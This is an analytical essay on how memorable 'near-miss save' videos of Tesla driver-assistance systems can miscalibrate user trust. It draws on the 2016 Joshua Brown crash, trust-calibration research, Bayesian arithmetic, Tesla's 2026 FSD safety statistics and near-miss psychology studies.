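# Memorable near-miss saves and the miscalibration of user trust in AI

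## The 2016 Tesla rescue video and what calibrated trust means

A near-miss save is an event in which people credit an AI system with narrowly preventing harm. Videos and stories of these saves spread easily, and they partly shape how much people think they can depend on a system. One of the best-documented cases is that of Joshua Brown, a 40-year-old former Navy SEAL from Canton, Ohio. In April 2016 he published a video of his Tesla Model S apparently steering itself out of the way of a truck. On 7 May he died in the same car when it drove into another truck. Autopilot, Tesla's system for automated steering and speed control, was on at the time.

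Brown posted the 41-second clip on YouTube on 5 April under the title "Autopilot Saves Model S". Jalopnik's *Man Killed In Self-Driving Tesla Recorded Video Of Autopilot Saving Him* quotes his description. He was on an interstate when a boom lift truck joined from a road on his left and cut across towards an exit on the right. "I actually wasn't watching that direction," he wrote. He noticed the danger only when the car sounded a warning to take over and swerved to the right, and then he took the wheel. He credited the car, which he called Tessy, and ended with praise for Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive. Musk shared the clip on Twitter on 17 April, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Driver in fatal Tesla autopilot crash was 'very impressed'*. Journalists also credited the car. Lucchesi, in *Elon Musk Shares Video of Tesla Model S Autopilot Avoiding Highway Collision*, written before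 the fatal crash, presented the clip as showing how quickly Autopilot reacts to danger.

It is unclear which of the car's functions turned the wheel. Brown credited Autopilot, but he also wrote that he had never before tested the car's "side collision avoidance", which sounds like a different function. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) report on the later crash, *Collision Between a Car Operating With Automated Vehicle Control Systems* (2017), describes a function that steers the car back to the middle of its lane when it drifts towards a vehicle alongside. But that function switches off whenever Autopilot's steering is on. It also corrects the Tesla's own drift, whereas in Brown's account the truck drifted.

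The warning chime does not settle the matter either. Brown believed that the car told him to take over as soon as it sensed the collision. But the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US vehicle safety regulator, says in *Automatic vehicle control systems* (2017) that the "Take Over Immediately" warning is triggered when the car crosses a lane line with no hands on the wheel, shortly after the driver has overridden the automatic steering or failed to switch it on. There may be other triggers, and Brown may have been right, but he was looking elsewhere at the time and was in a poor position to tell.

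### The crash and its causes

At 4:36 p.m. on 7 May, near Williston, Florida, a truck turned left across Brown's side of a divided highway. The Tesla hit the trailer at 74 mph, 9 mph over the limit, and passed underneath it, losing its roof. Neither Brown nor the car braked or steered. The weather was clear. NHTSA calculated that Brown could have seen the truck for at least seven seconds, and the NTSB used the sight lines to calculate an upper limit of 10.4 seconds.

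The car's records show that Brown had Autopilot on for 37 minutes of the 41-minute trip. In that time the system detected his hands on the wheel seven times, for a total of 25 seconds, or about 1 percent of the time. The longest stretch between alerts with no hands detected was nearly six minutes. The instrument panel displayed a warning to hold the wheel seven times, and a chime followed six of those warnings. He always touched the wheel before the louder second chime could sound, and the warning sequence began again. After each of the six chimes the system registered his hands for only one to three seconds, according to the Reuters story in Fortune's *Tesla Driver in Fatal 'Autopilot' Crash Got Numerous Warnings, Officials Say* (2017). He did respond to the warnings, but only as much as Tesla's software required.

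These figures don't directly measure where Brown was looking. The system measured torque on the steering wheel, which the NTSB called a poor stand-in for attention. A driver can rest a hand on the wheel without looking up, or watch the road with both hands in his lap. Brown's failure to respond to a truck in plain view is better evidence that he was inattentive.

The NTSB attributed the crash to a combination of the truck driver's failure to yield and Brown's inattention "due to overreliance on vehicle automation". It added that Tesla's design had contributed, since it let him disengage from driving for long periods and use the system in ways that Tesla warned against. The investigators could not determine the reason for his inattention. The truck driver had said that a film was playing in the car, which the family's lawyer called false. The NTSB found no evidence that any device was in use,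 though damage left its examination of the phone and one laptop inconclusive. Fortune's *Family of Tesla Driver Killed in Autopilot Crash Does Not Blame Car* (2017) reports that the family spoke of "a small window of time" in which neither Brown nor the car noticed the truck. The NTSB saw that moment as part of a much longer pattern of hands-off driving, from which it inferred overreliance.

It also wrote that Brown either did not know Tesla's guidance or did not heed it. The difference matters for miscalibrated trust, because a driver who does not know a system's limits has a false picture of it, but one who knows them and carries on may understand the system accurately and be taking a chance.

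The danger in May also differed from the one in April, so the rescue did not test the situation in which Brown died. In the clip, a vehicle going the same way came at the car from the side, while in Florida a vehicle crossed the road ahead. Tesla's automatic emergency braking acted only if radar and camera agreed, and the camera software classified vehicles using a large set of images of their rear ends, so it could not be expected to recognise the side of a trailer. None of the dozen manufacturers NHTSA asked had designed its braking for crossing traffic in cars up to the 2016 model year. On a test track, a Tesla and a Mercedes avoided most rear-end collisions, but neither responded effectively to a dummy vehicle crossing its path. NHTSA found no defect, since the car had performed as Tesla designed it.

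Nothing shows that the April rescue caused Brown's conduct in May, and the facts fit other explanations equally well. By the time of the clip he had driven the car more than 39,000 miles, and he wrote that he had "always been impressed" with it. Jalopnik counted more than 20 videos in which he demonstrated the car driving itself. His confidence was plainly high already, and months of uneventful use could account for it. Finding an effect of the rescue would require comparing his driving before and after 5 April, but the vehicle data that Tesla gave the NTSB covered only the 42 hours before the crash. Christopher Hart, a member of the board, came closest to a causal claim when he wrote in a concurring statement that owners impressed by the "amazing things" their cars can do may experiment to see how far they can push them. He was conjecturing about drivers in general and did not mention the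 clip.

### Partial driving automation

Brown's car had Level 2 automation, which steers and controls speed but requires the driver to supervise at all times. The levels come from SAE International, the engineering body whose scale regulators use, and run from 0 (no automation) to 5 (full automation). SAE's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021) calls Level 2 "partial driving automation". Its chart for the public, *SAE J3016 Levels of Driving Automation* (2022), states that you are driving even if your feet are off the pedals and you are not steering. The NTSB cites research going back to the 1990s which found that people are poor at monitoring automation that rarely requires them to intervene.

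This scale excludes systems that act only for a moment in a hazard. In the 2016 edition of its *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems*, SAE explains that they don't count as driving automation because they leave the driver's role unchanged. The brief swerve in the clip is evidence, at most, of how the car handles one kind of emergency. In Florida, Brown was depending on the car to drive for minutes at a time and to deal with whatever came up.

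In its manual, Tesla restricted automatic steering to highways and limited-access roads and required a fully attentive driver with hands on the wheel. The road near Williston had junctions and private driveways, yet the software would have let Brown set a speed of up to 90 mph there. Hart doubted that such instructions do much, writing that few owners read the manual and that the road was arguably a highway anyway. The NTSB recommended that manufacturers build the limits into the system and find better ways to sense whether a driver is paying attention. In September 2016, Tesla shortened the permitted hands-off time and began temporarily disabling automatic steering for drivers who received three warnings.

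The problem continued after those changes. In *Autopilot System Driver Controls* (2024), NHTSA reported on 956 crashes of Tesla cars. It set about half aside because the data were insufficient or because Autopilot was off or not to blame. In 211 of the remaining 467, the car hit something ahead that an attentive driver would have had time to avoid or to hit less hard. NHTSA concluded that there was a "critical safety gap" between what drivers expected of the system and what it could do, and it identified at least 13 fatal crashes in which foreseeable misuse apparently played a part. Tesla had by then recalled about two million cars to strengthen the warnings. Because the agency looked only at crashes, its findings do not show how common the gap is among all drivers. It also did not try to establish whether the expectations came from videos, advertising or the drivers' own experience.

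### Trust, reliance and reliability

Discussing overreliance, or a gap between expectation and capability, requires a few terms that people often confuse with one another. Most of them go back to the engineers John Lee and Katrina See. Their 2004 review, *Trust in automation*, drew on research about trust between people to explain why operators depend on machines too much or too little.

Reliability is a property of the system, defined as how often it does a given task correctly under stated conditions. Brown's car had one reliability for braking behind slower traffic and a different one, close to zero, for braking for a trailer across the road.

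Lee and See define trust as a user's attitude, the expectation that a system will help achieve some goal when the outcome is uncertain and the user stands to lose something. Reliance is what the user does, such as following the advice, handing over the task or ceasing to watch. Lee and See separate the two using a scheme from social psychology, in which beliefs shape attitudes, attitudes shape intentions, and intentions lead to behaviour if circumstances allow. Circumstances often prevent reliance from matching trust. An operator may trust an automatic controller but leave it off because switching it on takes more effort than it saves, while an overworked operator may rely on a system he thinks is mediocre. In Brown's case, "I am VERY impressed" is evidence of trust, and the steering-wheel record is evidence of reliance.

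Lee and See use "calibration" for the match between a user's trust in a system and the system's reliability, and the term applies equally well to reliance. Overreliance means relying on a system when its reliability does not warrant it. Lee and See give the example of the cruise ship Royal Majesty, whose navigation system malfunctioned and whose crew let it drift off course for 24 hours until it ran aground. Underreliance is the reverse, and their example is paper-mill operators who rejected automatic controllers and so lost much of the benefit.

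A user's general level of trust can be about right and still mislead, so Lee and See add two more measures. Resolution is how finely a user's trust distinguishes between better and worse performance. It is low if a system goes from excellent to poor and the user's trust barely changes. Specificity is how far trust attaches to a particular function or moment rather than to the whole machine. In his post, Brown singled out side collision avoidance, but he also praised the car as a whole, writing that "Tessy did great", and a driver who trusts the whole car has no particular reason to worry about crossing trucks.

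Lee and See also divide the information that trust can rest on into three kinds: performance (what the system has done), process (how it works) and purpose (what its designers built it for). A rescue video gives viewers information about performance and very little else. The fact that mattered in Florida was about purpose. The engineers had built the emergency braking to prevent rear-end collisions, which no one could have learned from any number of successful swerves.

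### A worked example

Suppose a system answers 100 questions and gets 80 right. Ada accepts every answer. Ben accepts 80 answers at random. Cleo accepts exactly the 80 that are right.

| User | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Right answers rejected | Wrong answers rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ada | 80 | 20 | 0 | 0 |
| Ben (on average) | 64 | 16 | 16 | 4 |
| Cleo | 80 | 0 | 0 | 20 |

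Ben and Cleo both rely on the system 80 percent of the time, which matches its reliability exactly, but only Cleo relies on it in the right cases. Ben accepts 16 answers that he should have rejected and rejects 16 that he should have accepted, so he both overrelies and underrelies. Judged only by their overall rates, Ben and Cleo would both seem perfectly calibrated, and Ada would seem overreliant.

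Ben's caution may not even help him. If he works out the rejected questions himself and is right a fraction *h* of the time, he gets 64 + 20*h* correct answers, against Ada's 80. He beats her only if *h* is above 0.8, meaning he is better at the task than the system, and then he would do better to ignore the system. A user who accepts a random share *r* of the answers gets 100 × [0.8*r* + *h*(1 − *r*)] questions right, which rises with *r* when *h* is below 0.8 and falls with *r* when *h* is above it. Matching the rate of reliance to the system's reliability is therefore never the best policy for someone who cannot tell good answers from bad, except in the trivial case where user and system are equally good, so the skill worth having is Cleo's ability to tell them apart.

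The arithmetic assumes that Ben is equally good at every question and that all mistakes are equally harmful. The second assumption is far from true in driving, where missing a truck can kill someone and an unnecessary glance at the road does almost no harm. This difference justifies the Level 2 rule that the driver must watch all the time, however good the system is on average.

### The trouble with measuring trust

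If a researcher asked Ada, Ben and Cleo to rate their trust in the system from one to ten, all three might well answer eight. Many studies collect only a general rating like this and never compare it with the system's performance, so they can show that trust rose or fell but not whether it became more accurate.

*Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations* (Ryser, Allwein and Schlippe, 2025) shows how easily researchers can skip this step. They surveyed 192 people, nearly all in Germany, Switzerland and Austria, about ChatGPT and its hallucinations, meaning plausible but false statements. About half of the users reported that hallucinations had left their trust unchanged, 20 percent that it had dropped a little and 31 percent that it had dropped a lot. The researchers conclude that users calibrate their trust to the context, but they did not check how often ChatGPT was right on the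 tasks these people gave it. One participant put their trust at 90 to 95 percent, which could be too high, too low or exactly right. Another trusted the answers fully where a mistake would not matter, and 70 to 80 percent where the answer had to be correct. This is sensible, but ChatGPT does not become less accurate when the stakes are higher. This person is adjusting their standard for relying on it, which they could do even with a quite mistaken idea of its reliability.

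Experiments that record behaviour have a different weakness. Benk and Sokol (2026), in *Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment*, point out that researchers treat trust and reliance as separate concepts but measure them in largely the same way, for instance by counting how often people follow the system's predictions. Such a count records reliance, but it cannot distinguish a user who believes in the system from one who is in a hurry. It also cannot distinguish Ben from Cleo unless the researcher notes which predictions were correct.

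Benk and Sokol also raise a more basic objection, that calibration presupposes that somebody knows the correct answer. They imagine a hiker at a fork in the trail, with a storm coming, whose AI tool recommends the left path because it is shorter. The path is shorter, but it has no trees for shelter, and the hiker slips on the wet ground and is hurt. The tool deserved trust about distance, but the decision still went badly because distance was not the only thing that mattered. They accept that calibration is a useful aim for well-defined problems. Braking for a crossing truck is such a problem, because NHTSA could test it on a track and a driver's trust in it can be checked against the result. Deciding whether to change careers on a chatbot's advice is not well defined in this way. A researcher can record what people believe and do, but will struggle to say whether they rely on the advice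 too much.

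## How much one rescue shows about a system's reliability

Swerving to avoid a collision is a well-defined task, so a rescue should be some evidence of how reliably a car performs it. The strength of that evidence depends on what would have happened without the system and how many similar dangers nobody filmed, and a video rarely shows either.

A near miss is an event that could well have ended in harm but did not, largely by chance. In a near-miss save, people credit an AI system with preventing the harm. They may be wrong, and the footage often does not show whether they are right.

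### Four events that look alike on video

Sometimes the system really did prevent the harm. InsideEVs' *'The Car Stopped Itself'* covers a TikTok clip of one such save. The article attributes it to emergency braking and other functions that come with every new Tesla and stay on in the background. Viewers could easily assume that the car was running Autopilot or Full Self-Driving (FSD), a more capable package that then cost $12,000 and still requires the driver to supervise. If so, the rescue was real but was no evidence about FSD, and a viewer who watched the road less while using FSD because of the clip would be crediting the wrong product.

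A lucky escape can look much the same on video as a rescue by the system. Suppose a truck drifts towards a car, the car sounds a warning, and the truck's driver happens to look up and steer back. The video would show a warning followed by an escape, even though the warning made no difference.

The driver, not the system, may have prevented the crash. According to InsideEVs' *Tesla Model 3 Cameras Catch Crash, Prove Car's Agility*, the YouTuber Mac McIntire steered his Model 3 clear of a freeway crash and at first wondered why its safety features had not engaged. He concluded that he had taken control before they could. Another Model 3 owner, who was less sure, posted a clip in 2019 and wrote that the swerve in it "is not me", but also that they did not really remember and only thought it was the car. The motoring site The Drive noted that Autopilot was off, though some of the car's other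 collision-avoidance functions are on by default. Both vehicles in that collision needed towing, so the owner was crediting the Tesla with preventing a worse crash, which is even harder to check.

Finally, the system may have helped create the danger it then escaped. Electrek's *Tesla Full Self-Driving can now take over manual driving* describes an earlier case where version 14 of FSD swerved towards a ditch for no reason. If a car did that and then corrected itself, a clip that began mid-swerve would look like a rescue.

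Telling these cases apart means working out what would have happened without the system, either at the last second or for the whole trip. Joshua Brown said he was looking away when the truck in his clip cut across. If the car's functions had failed a second before the swerve, the truck might well have hit him. But if he had been driving unaided from the start of the trip, he might have been watching. Imagining a last-second failure tests only whether a function worked. Somebody deciding how to drive needs to compare the whole trip with and without the system, to judge whether having it made the driver safer.

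### "It saved me, so I can rely on it"

A driver who reasons this way is assuming a good deal. Spelled out, the argument runs:

1. I was about to come to harm.
2. The system prevented it.
3. A system that prevents one harm of this kind will prevent nearly all of them.
4. The dangers I am going to meet are of this kind.
5. A system that prevents nearly all of them does not need me to watch.

Drivers are often poor judges of how much danger they were in. In a September 2026 post on the forum Free Republic, *Tesla's latest software update is a biggie*, Tesla owner eastexsteve (2026) wrote that under FSD the car had avoided "two fatal high-speed crashes that we never saw coming". Someone who did not see a crash coming is badly placed to judge whether it would have happened or killed anyone. A swerve around a phantom obstacle might feel much the same to the driver. The owner may be right, and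 the car's logs might confirm it, but readers cannot check this from the post.

The four cases above raise the question of whether the system deserves the credit. Even if it does, later dangers may be of a different kind, as the crossing truck in Florida was for Brown. A function that works well on a divided highway may not switch on in a village street.

High reliability also doesn't make it safe to stop watching. If a system handles 99 percent of dangerous events and an attentive driver catches nine in ten of those it misses, together they fail in one event in a thousand. If the driver stops watching, the failure rate rises tenfold, to one in a hundred, even though the system is as good as before. To justify looking away, a driver would need to know that watching adds almost nothing, and a rescue in which the driver played no part is no evidence of that.

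This leaves the step from one rescue to nearly all of them, which a little arithmetic can test.

### What one save is worth

Call a system good if it handles 99 percent of dangerous events and mediocre if it handles 90 percent. (Both figures are invented.) A driver has no idea which kind is in the car and gives each an even chance. Then the car handles one dangerous event. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, gives the new chance that the system is good:

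0.99 × 0.5 / (0.99 × 0.5 + 0.90 × 0.5) ≈ 0.52

The save has moved the driver from 50 percent to 52. If the system had failed instead, the sum would have been:

0.01 × 0.5 / (0.01 × 0.5 + 0.10 × 0.5) ≈ 0.09

The two results are so unequal because both systems usually succeed, while a failure is ten times as likely from the mediocre system as from the good one. Each save multiplies the odds that the system is good by 1.1, and each failure divides them by 10, so it takes about 24 saves to offset one failure. Starting from even odds, a driver would need 31 saves in a row to be 95 percent sure of having the good system, and even that assumes that the events are independent and that the driver has left none out. The owner on Free Republic wrote that after two saves the car was "batting a thousand". Two saves would raise the chance that the system is good from 50 to 55 percent, and a mediocre system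 would handle both events 81 percent of the time.

However, one save is stronger evidence when the alternative is a much less reliable system, so the driver's argument is partly right. If the alternative is a system that handles only 10 percent of dangerous events, one save raises the probability that the car has the good system from 50 percent to 91 percent. A save is therefore strong evidence that a system can do something at all, but weak evidence that it does so nearly every time. Someone who believed that no car could steer itself around an obstacle should drop that belief after one clear case. Dismissing every save as an anecdote would also be a mistake, and could be dangerous if it led a driver to turn off emergency braking.

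A rescue is even weaker evidence if the system may not have caused it. Suppose that four in five frightening moments would end harmlessly even if the system did nothing, because somebody brakes or the gap turns out to be wide enough. A harmless ending then has a probability of 99.8 percent with the good system and 98 percent with the mediocre one, so seeing one raises the chance that the driver has the good system only to 50.5 percent. A crash is still ten times as likely with the mediocre system, so it still lowers that chance to 9 percent.

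### Selection and the denominator

So far the driver has seen whatever happened, but people who watch clips see only what somebody chose to post. Over a million dangerous events, the good system produces 990,000 saves and the mediocre one 900,000, so either could supply years of rescue clips. If owners post only saves, every clip shows a save whichever system is in the cars, and a viewer who starts out 50 percent sure that it is the good one should still be 50 percent sure after a hundred videos. The number of clips would help only if the viewer also knew what share of saves people post and how many dangerous events there were in total. That total is the denominator, and the clips don't show it.

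This is a selection effect, a distortion caused when some outcomes are more likely than others to reach an audience. It can also give failures more attention than rescues. In October 2026 the California Highway Patrol released dashcam video of a Tesla hitting one of its cruisers and injuring two people. Viviani (2026) reported in *Dashcam* that the driver said he had been asleep while the car drove itself. InsideEVs' *Watch How Tesla Autopilot Allegedly Saved This Tesla Owner's Life* complains that most coverage of these systems comes from concern about them, and that even a possible link to an accident makes headlines.

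If a failure were ten times as likely as a save to reach the public, saves would make up 91 percent of what people see of the good system, almost the same as the 90 percent in the mediocre system's complete record. Saves would make up only 47 percent of what people see of the mediocre system. People who did not allow for this uneven publicity would underrate both systems and might refuse help they ought to accept. Combining rescue clips with crash clips therefore does not give the true rate unless somebody knows how each kind was selected.

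Even a complete count of saves per danger wouldn't show how many of the dangers the system itself caused, which matters to a driver. Here are two more invented systems, each with a million miles of driving.

| System | Dangers from outside | Dangers it creates | Saves | Crashes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steady | 10 | 0 | 9 | 1 |
| Erratic | 10 | 4 | 12.9 | 1.1 |

The erratic system handles 99 percent of the dangers that come from outside and three of the four that it causes. It produces more saves than the steady system and handles a larger share of all dangers (92 percent against 90), but it crashes more often. Its owners would also have more rescue videos to share. Finding the difference in safety would require measuring crashes per mile, because even a careful count of saves would not reveal it.

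### Tesla's collision-evasion feature

Automatic Collision Evasion, which Tesla released in September 2026, raises nearly all of these difficulties. It lets FSD take over from a person who is driving manually. According to the release notes in Tessie's *Version 2026.27.6* (2026), it activates FSD "to try to keep your vehicle safe and then continue driving". It may do so when the car detects that the driver is not paying enough attention, for instance while reaching towards the back seat, or may have switched FSD off by accident. The notes for version 2026.27.5, which eastexsteve quotes, list another trigger, a frontal collision that braking alone may not avoid.

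Gear Live's *Tesla's FSD Can Now Take the Wheel While You're the One Driving* (2026) reports some limits on the manoeuvre. It works only on divided roads and below 85 mph. During the manoeuvre, the accelerator does nothing, and the brake pedal slows the car further without cancelling it. To stop the manoeuvre, the driver has to steer forcefully against the car.

On 28 September, an owner called Spencer posted one of the first clips. He wrote that the feature had "worked flawlessly" and that FSD had "reengaged itself just as I was about to hit a curb". According to AutoSpies' *Tesla's Guardian Angel Collision Evasion In Action* (2026), Ashok Elluswamy, who leads Tesla's AI team, shared the clip with the words "A guardian angel always looking out for you."

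If the clip is accurate, it is good evidence that the feature can work, but not that it "always" does. It is also unclear which of the four cases the clip belongs to. "Reengaged" suggests that FSD had been on shortly before. If Spencer had switched it off by accident, which is one of the situations Tesla designed the feature for, then the handover between car and driver created some of the danger. Catching that error is useful, but the error could not have happened in a car without FSD.

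The most important figure for a feature like this is how often it acts when it should not. Tesla has not published that figure, as Gear Live points out. Electrek warns that with too many false activations the feature could cause the crashes it is meant to prevent, and that steering by mistake is riskier than braking by mistake. Because real emergencies are rare, false activations can easily outnumber them. Suppose a car meets one emergency in 200,000 miles, swerves correctly in 99 percent of emergencies, and swerves needlessly once in 100,000 miles. About two in three of its swerves would then be mistakes. Many would end harmlessly, and a driver who believes that the car detects more than people do might mistake some of them for rescues.

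Gear Live predicted that the first real evidence would come from owners posting clips of the car steering when it should not have. Such clips would show that false activations happen, as Spencer's suggests that correct ones do, but no number of clips would provide a rate for either. To provide one, Tesla would have to publish the number of activations, the share that a reviewer judged necessary, the emergencies in which the feature stayed off, and the miles people drove with it available. The company has been releasing the software in waves, and if it picked the cars for each wave at random, it could compare crashes among cars that had the feature with crashes among those still waiting for it.

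### What the public can count in 2026

For FSD as a whole, Tesla publishes miles driven as well as collisions. In early 2026 it reported 830 major collisions in the United States and Canada over roughly 4.4 billion miles with FSD on, or one every 5.3 million miles, according to Drive Tesla Canada's *Tesla Releases New FSD Safety Stats After Crossing 8.2 Billion Miles Driven*. This rate is better evidence of reliability than any number of rescue clips, but people disagree about what to compare it with.

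According to a letter from Senator Markey's office, Tesla's chief financial officer called a car using FSD "10x safer" than one driven by a human, the board's chair repeated this to shareholders, and Elon Musk showed a chart with the claim "85% less crashes". In May 2026, Reuters asked 11 traffic-safety researchers to review Tesla's method, and ten described the statistics as misleading marketing, according to the insurance trade publication Carrier Management (2026).

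One of their objections is that Tesla counted its own crashes only if an airbag had deployed, while the federal figure included every crash that needed a tow truck, many of them much milder. Electrek (2026), citing the Reuters findings, reported that this mismatch alone inflated the claimed safety advantage by a factor of three. Correcting for it would shrink a tenfold advantage to little more than threefold. Kirkham (2026) explained in *US senators ask for review of Tesla’s ‘Full Self-Driving’ safety data* that Tesla also compared its cars with the average American vehicle, which is much older and lacks many newer safety features. Koopman, a safety researcher who dismissed the company's report as "marketing puffery", notes in *New Tesla FSD safety data* that Tesla acknowledges an average age of more than 12 years for those vehicles.

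Tesla concedes that differences between its data and the government's may skew the comparison in either direction. It cites an NHTSA estimate that drivers do not report 60 percent of property-damage crashes and 32 percent of injury crashes to the police. Unless analysts correct for this underreporting, it makes ordinary driving look safer than it is. Tesla maintains that the gap is too large for such problems to explain.

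Tesla's *Article 39*, a dashboard of evidence the company assembled to win approval for FSD in Europe, offers a better comparison. It compares FSD with Teslas driven manually with the active safety features on, which largely removes the objection about old cars. Major collisions were 40 to 69 percent less frequent with FSD, depending on the type of road. The rate for manual driving was therefore 1.7 to 3.2 times as high, a substantial difference if it is real, but much less than tenfold. The dashboard does show a tenfold difference on arterial roads, but only against Teslas driven without the active safety features.

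Tesla acknowledges on the dashboard that it separated these numbers by type of road but could not adjust for traffic density, weather, time of day or the difficulty of the situation. Drivers choose when to use FSD, and if they tend to switch it off in heavy rain or before an awkward junction, the hardest miles count as manual driving. Tesla names "potential selection effects" and warns against treating the results as causal estimates. Yet on the same dashboard it presents a compilation of clips, including last-second escapes from collisions, as "qualitative validation" of the system's competence. The clips can illustrate what FSD is able to do, but viewers cannot tell how many other recordings Tesla had to choose from.

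All these rates describe FSD together with a person who is supposed to be watching and sometimes takes over, so they don't show whether a driver can safely pay less attention. Tesla itself lists the driver's ability to take control among the reasons for the low collision rates. To estimate FSD's performance alone from the figure of one major collision in 5.3 million miles, one would need to know how often drivers intervened and how many of those interventions prevented a crash.

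Tesla is collecting some data on driver interventions. According to the September release notes in Tessie, drivers can choose a reason on the screen after taking over and see how far they have gone without an intervention. The app will also show their longest intervention-free streak. Tesla had already made self-driving statistics easy to share from the phone. The longest streak is a selected success, since it leaves out every other run. It also depends on how closely the driver watches, because someone who rarely looks up will seldom see a reason to intervene.

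Outsiders can check the company's figures against federal crash reports. Since 2021, NHTSA has required manufacturers to report a crash if driver assistance was on within 30 seconds of the impact and someone was hurt or killed or a vehicle needed towing. *Tracking the fatal Tesla Autopilot and FSD crashes hidden in its data* (Lambert, 2026) counts nearly 4,000 Tesla crashes, about 85 percent of the industry's reports. This does not show that Tesla's system is worse than others, because the reports omit the miles driven, which are needed to calculate a crash rate, and Lambert believes Tesla's customers drive more miles with driver assistance than anyone else's.

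The reports often omit the circumstances as well. Lambert found that Tesla redacts the narrative in 99.9 percent of its reports as confidential business information, along with the software version and whether the road was one the system was meant for. GM, Ford, Honda and Toyota redact almost no narratives. Without those fields, an outsider cannot tell one version of FSD from another or learn what kind of situation it failed in. The place, month, vehicle, speed and time remain visible, and Lambert uses them to match reports to accidents in the local news. In *Data confirms Autopilot/FSD was active in crash that killed a mother*, Lambert (2026) matched one report to the crash of a Model Y that left an Alabama highway and killed Kayleigh Page, 29. Tesla's data indicated that driver assistance was engaged, but the company redacted its account of what happened.

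The recorded severity of a crash can also change later. Fortune (2026) describes a Tesla robotaxi that hit an SUV at 2 mph in July 2025. Tesla first reported only property damage, then updated the report to say that someone had gone to hospital. An analyst who downloaded the data before the update would have counted the crash as harmless.

In June 2026, Senators Edward Markey and Richard Blumenthal asked NHTSA whether it had ever evaluated Tesla's claims or requested the data behind them, and urged it to strengthen its reporting rules. According to Kirkham, the agency replied that it was reviewing the letter. For now, the public can see Tesla's crash rate but not the records behind it, and the federal list of crashes doesn't include miles driven.

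### Why a close call can reassure people

The arithmetic shows what people should conclude from a rescue, but the closest psychological research on what they do conclude concerns hurricanes and spacecraft. Robin Dillon and Catherine Tinsley of Georgetown University asked why organisations learn from disasters but not from narrow escapes. Their 2008 paper, *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk*, proposed that people count near misses as successes, and so feel safer about a situation that is as dangerous as before.

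In one experiment, participants judged a space mission manager who made the same decisions in every version of the story, but whose mission succeeded, failed, or escaped failure through luck. They rated the lucky manager much closer to the successful one than to the one whose mission failed. In another, participants decided whether to drive a Mars rover on through dangerous weather. Everyone saw the same data on failures, but one group also read a paragraph about earlier near misses (shown in Dillon and Tinsley's supplementary material). That group was more willing to take the risk. Dillon and Tinsley distinguish calculated risk, the statistical figure, from felt risk, the sense of how dangerous something is. They explain that the extra paragraph lowered people's felt risk even though they could see the figures.

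The two then studied hurricanes with Matthew Cronin. In experiments from 2011, people who learned that earlier storms had spared a house by luck were less willing to buy flood insurance, whether they were members of the general public or had a special interest in natural disasters. The researchers also varied the stated probability of damage when people had to decide whether to evacuate, and the near misses still had a strong effect.

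A close call does not always reassure people, though. In a 2012 follow-up paper, Tinsley, Dillon and Cronin found that people who interpret a near miss as a disaster that did not occur underestimate the next danger and take more risks, while those who interpret it as a disaster that almost happened become more cautious (abstract quoted in Schneier, *The Effects of Near Misses on Risk Decision-Making*, 2015). They call the first kind of near miss "resilient" and the second "vulnerable". The same pattern appeared in decisions about hurricane evacuation, Caribbean cruises and deep-water oil drilling. AIHA, an association of workplace health and safety professionals, has published a summary of this research which concludes that people find near misses reassuring far more often than alarming.

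A later hurricane experiment points to one reason. Participants who heard about an earlier harmless near miss took fewer precautions than either those who heard nothing or those whose near miss came with conspicuous bad news. Appetite for risk was the same in all the groups, but the harmless near miss had made participants more optimistic, and that optimism accounted for the drop in precautions. A companion experiment tested messages about the hazard's risk as a remedy. The difficulty with any such message is that the earlier participants already had the probabilities and still took comfort from the near miss.

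None of these experiments involved an AI system, and the researchers did not extend their findings to AI saves. The 2012 paper restricts near misses to good outcomes that came about by chance, and it excludes last-minute rescues. This matters because a lucky escape is no evidence of protection, so people who feel safer after one are making a mistake. People are right to feel slightly safer after a genuine save by their car, as in the move from 50 percent to 52, and a claim that they are biased requires evidence that they moved too far.

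The research therefore applies most directly when luck or the driver averted the harm but the owner credits the car. It also fits viewers of clips fairly well, since most participants read about near misses rather than living through them. Both interpretations are easy to recognise in rescue videos. Brown titled his 41-second clip "Autopilot Saves Model S", which encourages the resilient reading, as does Elluswamy's "guardian angel". A title such as "I wasn't looking and a truck nearly hit me" would have encouraged the vulnerable reading.

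Near misses can make people optimistic about different things. Someone whose house has survived three hurricanes may decide that hurricanes are not so bad, while someone whose car has swerved around a truck may still think trucks are deadly but decide that the car is very good. Both may take fewer precautions, but a remedy that helps one could fail with the other. A warning about the danger of storms addresses the homeowner's mistake, but a warning about the danger of the road might make the driver more grateful for the car.

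Researchers could test this directly by telling drivers that a system is equally likely to be good or mediocre, then splitting them into three groups. One group would watch a clip of a rescue with a title praising the car, another would watch the same clip with a title about the driver's inattention, and the third would watch no clip. Researchers could then ask each group how likely the system is to be good, and record how often people look at the road in a simulator. An average answer far above 52 percent in the first group would be evidence of overtrust, and fewer glances at the road would show that the overtrust had affected behaviour.

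## Whether memorable cases distort judgement

People often confuse two explanations of how a rescue clip could raise trust too far. One is the availability heuristic, which means judging how frequent or likely something is by how easily examples come to mind. A viewer who can easily picture a rescue may think rescues are common. The other is vividness. A clip is concrete and exciting, so it may persuade people more than a dull report of the same event. Vividness and ease of recall don't always go together, since a dull fact that people hear every day is easy to recall, and a viewer may forget an exciting clip within a week. The evidence for availability is much stronger than the evidence for vividness.

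### Judging frequency by ease of recall

*Availability* (Tversky and Kahneman, 1973) describes judging frequency by ease of recall as a shortcut that usually works, because common things are generally easier to recall than rare ones. People are also good at judging how easily they can recall things. In one study, participants had seven seconds to guess how many members of a category, such as flowers or Russian novelists, they could name in two minutes. Across 16 categories, the average guesses correlated strongly (0.93) with the numbers people actually named.

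Judging how common something is by how easily examples come to mind fails when something other than frequency makes them easy to recall. Tversky and Kahneman asked 152 people whether each of five consonants (K, L, N, R and V) appears more often as the first or third letter of English words. All five are more common as the third letter, but words are much easier to recall by their first letter, and 105 people chose the first letter for most of the consonants. Offering money for accuracy made no difference.

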